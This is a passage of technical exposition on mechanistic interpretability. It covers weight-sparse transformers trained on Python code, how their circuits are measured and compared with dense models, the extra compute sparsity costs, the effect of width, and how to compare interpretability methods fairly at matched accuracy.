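Another approach makes the weights so sparse that single neurons become interpretable, without dividing the neurons into groups. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried this at OpenAI on small transformers that predict Python code.

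After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept every weight at the start and gradually reduced the fraction kept over the first half of training, to about one in a thousand in the sparsest models. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at several points in the network. With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the shared vector. Spreading a feature over many neurons uses connections that the network needs elsewhere.

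Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and other components that could reach a fixed loss while everything else stayed frozen at its average activation. They measured the size of this circuit by counting the non-zero weights between its components. Sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with a similar pretraining loss, which measures general next-token prediction.

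Part of that difference comes from how they counted. Their search removes whole components but not individual weights. In a dense model, every weight between two remaining components counts, even if it does nothing, whereas in a sparse model most such weights are already zero. The smaller circuits in Golechha and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network have a similar problem, since sparsity alone could explain some of the improvement.

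Other evidence doesn't depend on counting weights. The circuit for closing strings had 12 components and nine connections, and the researchers could explain the whole mechanism. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, another records which kind it is, and an attention head copies that information to the end of the string. Switching off only the circuits' components severely damaged performance on the tasks.

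Understanding a circuit also let the researchers predict mistakes. The circuit for nested lists averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so a long list should dilute the signal. As predicted, the full model failed on long lists, and so did dense models of similar ability.

These models still had some polysemantic neurons. In the more complex tasks, a concept was often spread over several neurons that also did other things, though less so than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that their models were still too narrow.

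Another test replaced each activation in a circuit with one of two values to see whether the circuit's features were simply on or off. At a fixed total number of weights, models with more non-zero weights generally did better on this test, even though their circuits were larger.

### What width recovers

Setting more of a model's weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrinks its circuits but makes its predictions worse. Widening the layers while keeping the same number of non-zero weights gives smaller circuits and better predictions. The wider model can place its connections in more ways, and each neuron has fewer of them.

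This is similar to widening a layer with the weights that blocks save. If one weight in a thousand is non-zero, a matrix can have about 32 times as many rows and columns as a dense one with the same number of non-zero weights, so features have many more neurons to occupy. Gao and colleagues could not scale this beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. A computer that stores all the zeros in their weight matrices does a thousand times as many multiplications as it would for dense matrices with the same number of non-zero weights.

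Skipping the zeros is difficult because graphics processors work fastest on solid blocks of numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the units built for such blocks handle about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip handles about 60 trillion. The researchers found that using the slower units to skip zeros was worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were non-zero. Another problem is that training calculates a gradient for every weight, including the zeros, to decide which weights to keep.

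Modules have a practical advantage over unrestricted sparsity because a block-diagonal matrix consists of smaller dense matrices, which graphics processors handle well. If blocks could make neurons as readable as unrestricted sparsity does, they would do so with far less computation, but none of the experiments with modular penalties has shown that they can.

Gao and colleagues also tried to explain an existing dense model instead of replacing it. They trained a sparse model alongside the dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's record of which quotation mark opened a string and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. This approach could keep the dense model's speed, but training the sparse model would still take extra computation. The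 researchers describe these results as preliminary.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. The tests covered one of Gao and colleagues' models, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and Pythia-70M. The matched pair is the fairer comparison, because Pythia was trained on different text. The paper also counts zeros as trivially interpretable. In a model where 99.9% of the weights are zero, that makes nearly every weight interpretable by definition, so only the result for non-zero weights is informative.

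### Comparing networks at the same accuracy

A network that has learned less may have fewer features and smaller circuits, so a method can appear to make a network more interpretable when it has only made the network less capable.

Among the pruned networks, for example, the eigenvalue penalty lowered the n-cut but also reduced accuracy by 3.8 points, to 89.6%. If Filan and colleagues had pruned the unpenalized network further, until its accuracy was also 89.6%, its n-cut would probably have fallen too. Only the remaining difference in n-cut would be a benefit of the penalty.

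Ranka and colleagues tried to correct for accuracy by fitting a line to all nine of their networks that predicts the number of active autoencoder features from accuracy. Of the three networks with the strongest penalty, two had 54 and 37 fewer features than predicted and the other had 21 more, an average of about 23 fewer. The total drop in features was 140, so accuracy could account for about five-sixths of it, unless the penalty lowered accuracy and the number of features separately. The researchers acknowledge that comparing networks matched for accuracy would settle the question, and leave that test to future work.

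Matching the baseline's accuracy to the modular network's is difficult because every way of lowering it changes something else. A narrower baseline has fewer neurons for its features, so it may have more superposition, which would make the modular network look better by comparison. Stopping the baseline's training early may leave its features only partly formed. Gao and colleagues found that training their sparse models on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

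A better way to compare methods is to train models with each one at several strengths and widths, plot accuracy against interpretability, and compare the methods where their accuracies overlap. Gao and colleagues did this for sparsity and width. Golechha and colleagues propose a similar study of clusterability and performance on harder tasks and larger models.

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens, because two networks with the same average accuracy might still be good at different things. The losses were strongly correlated, about as strongly as those of two dense models trained from different random starting points. The same tokens therefore seem to be easy or hard for both kinds of model, so the sparse models' smaller circuits are unlikely to result from learning a different part of the task.
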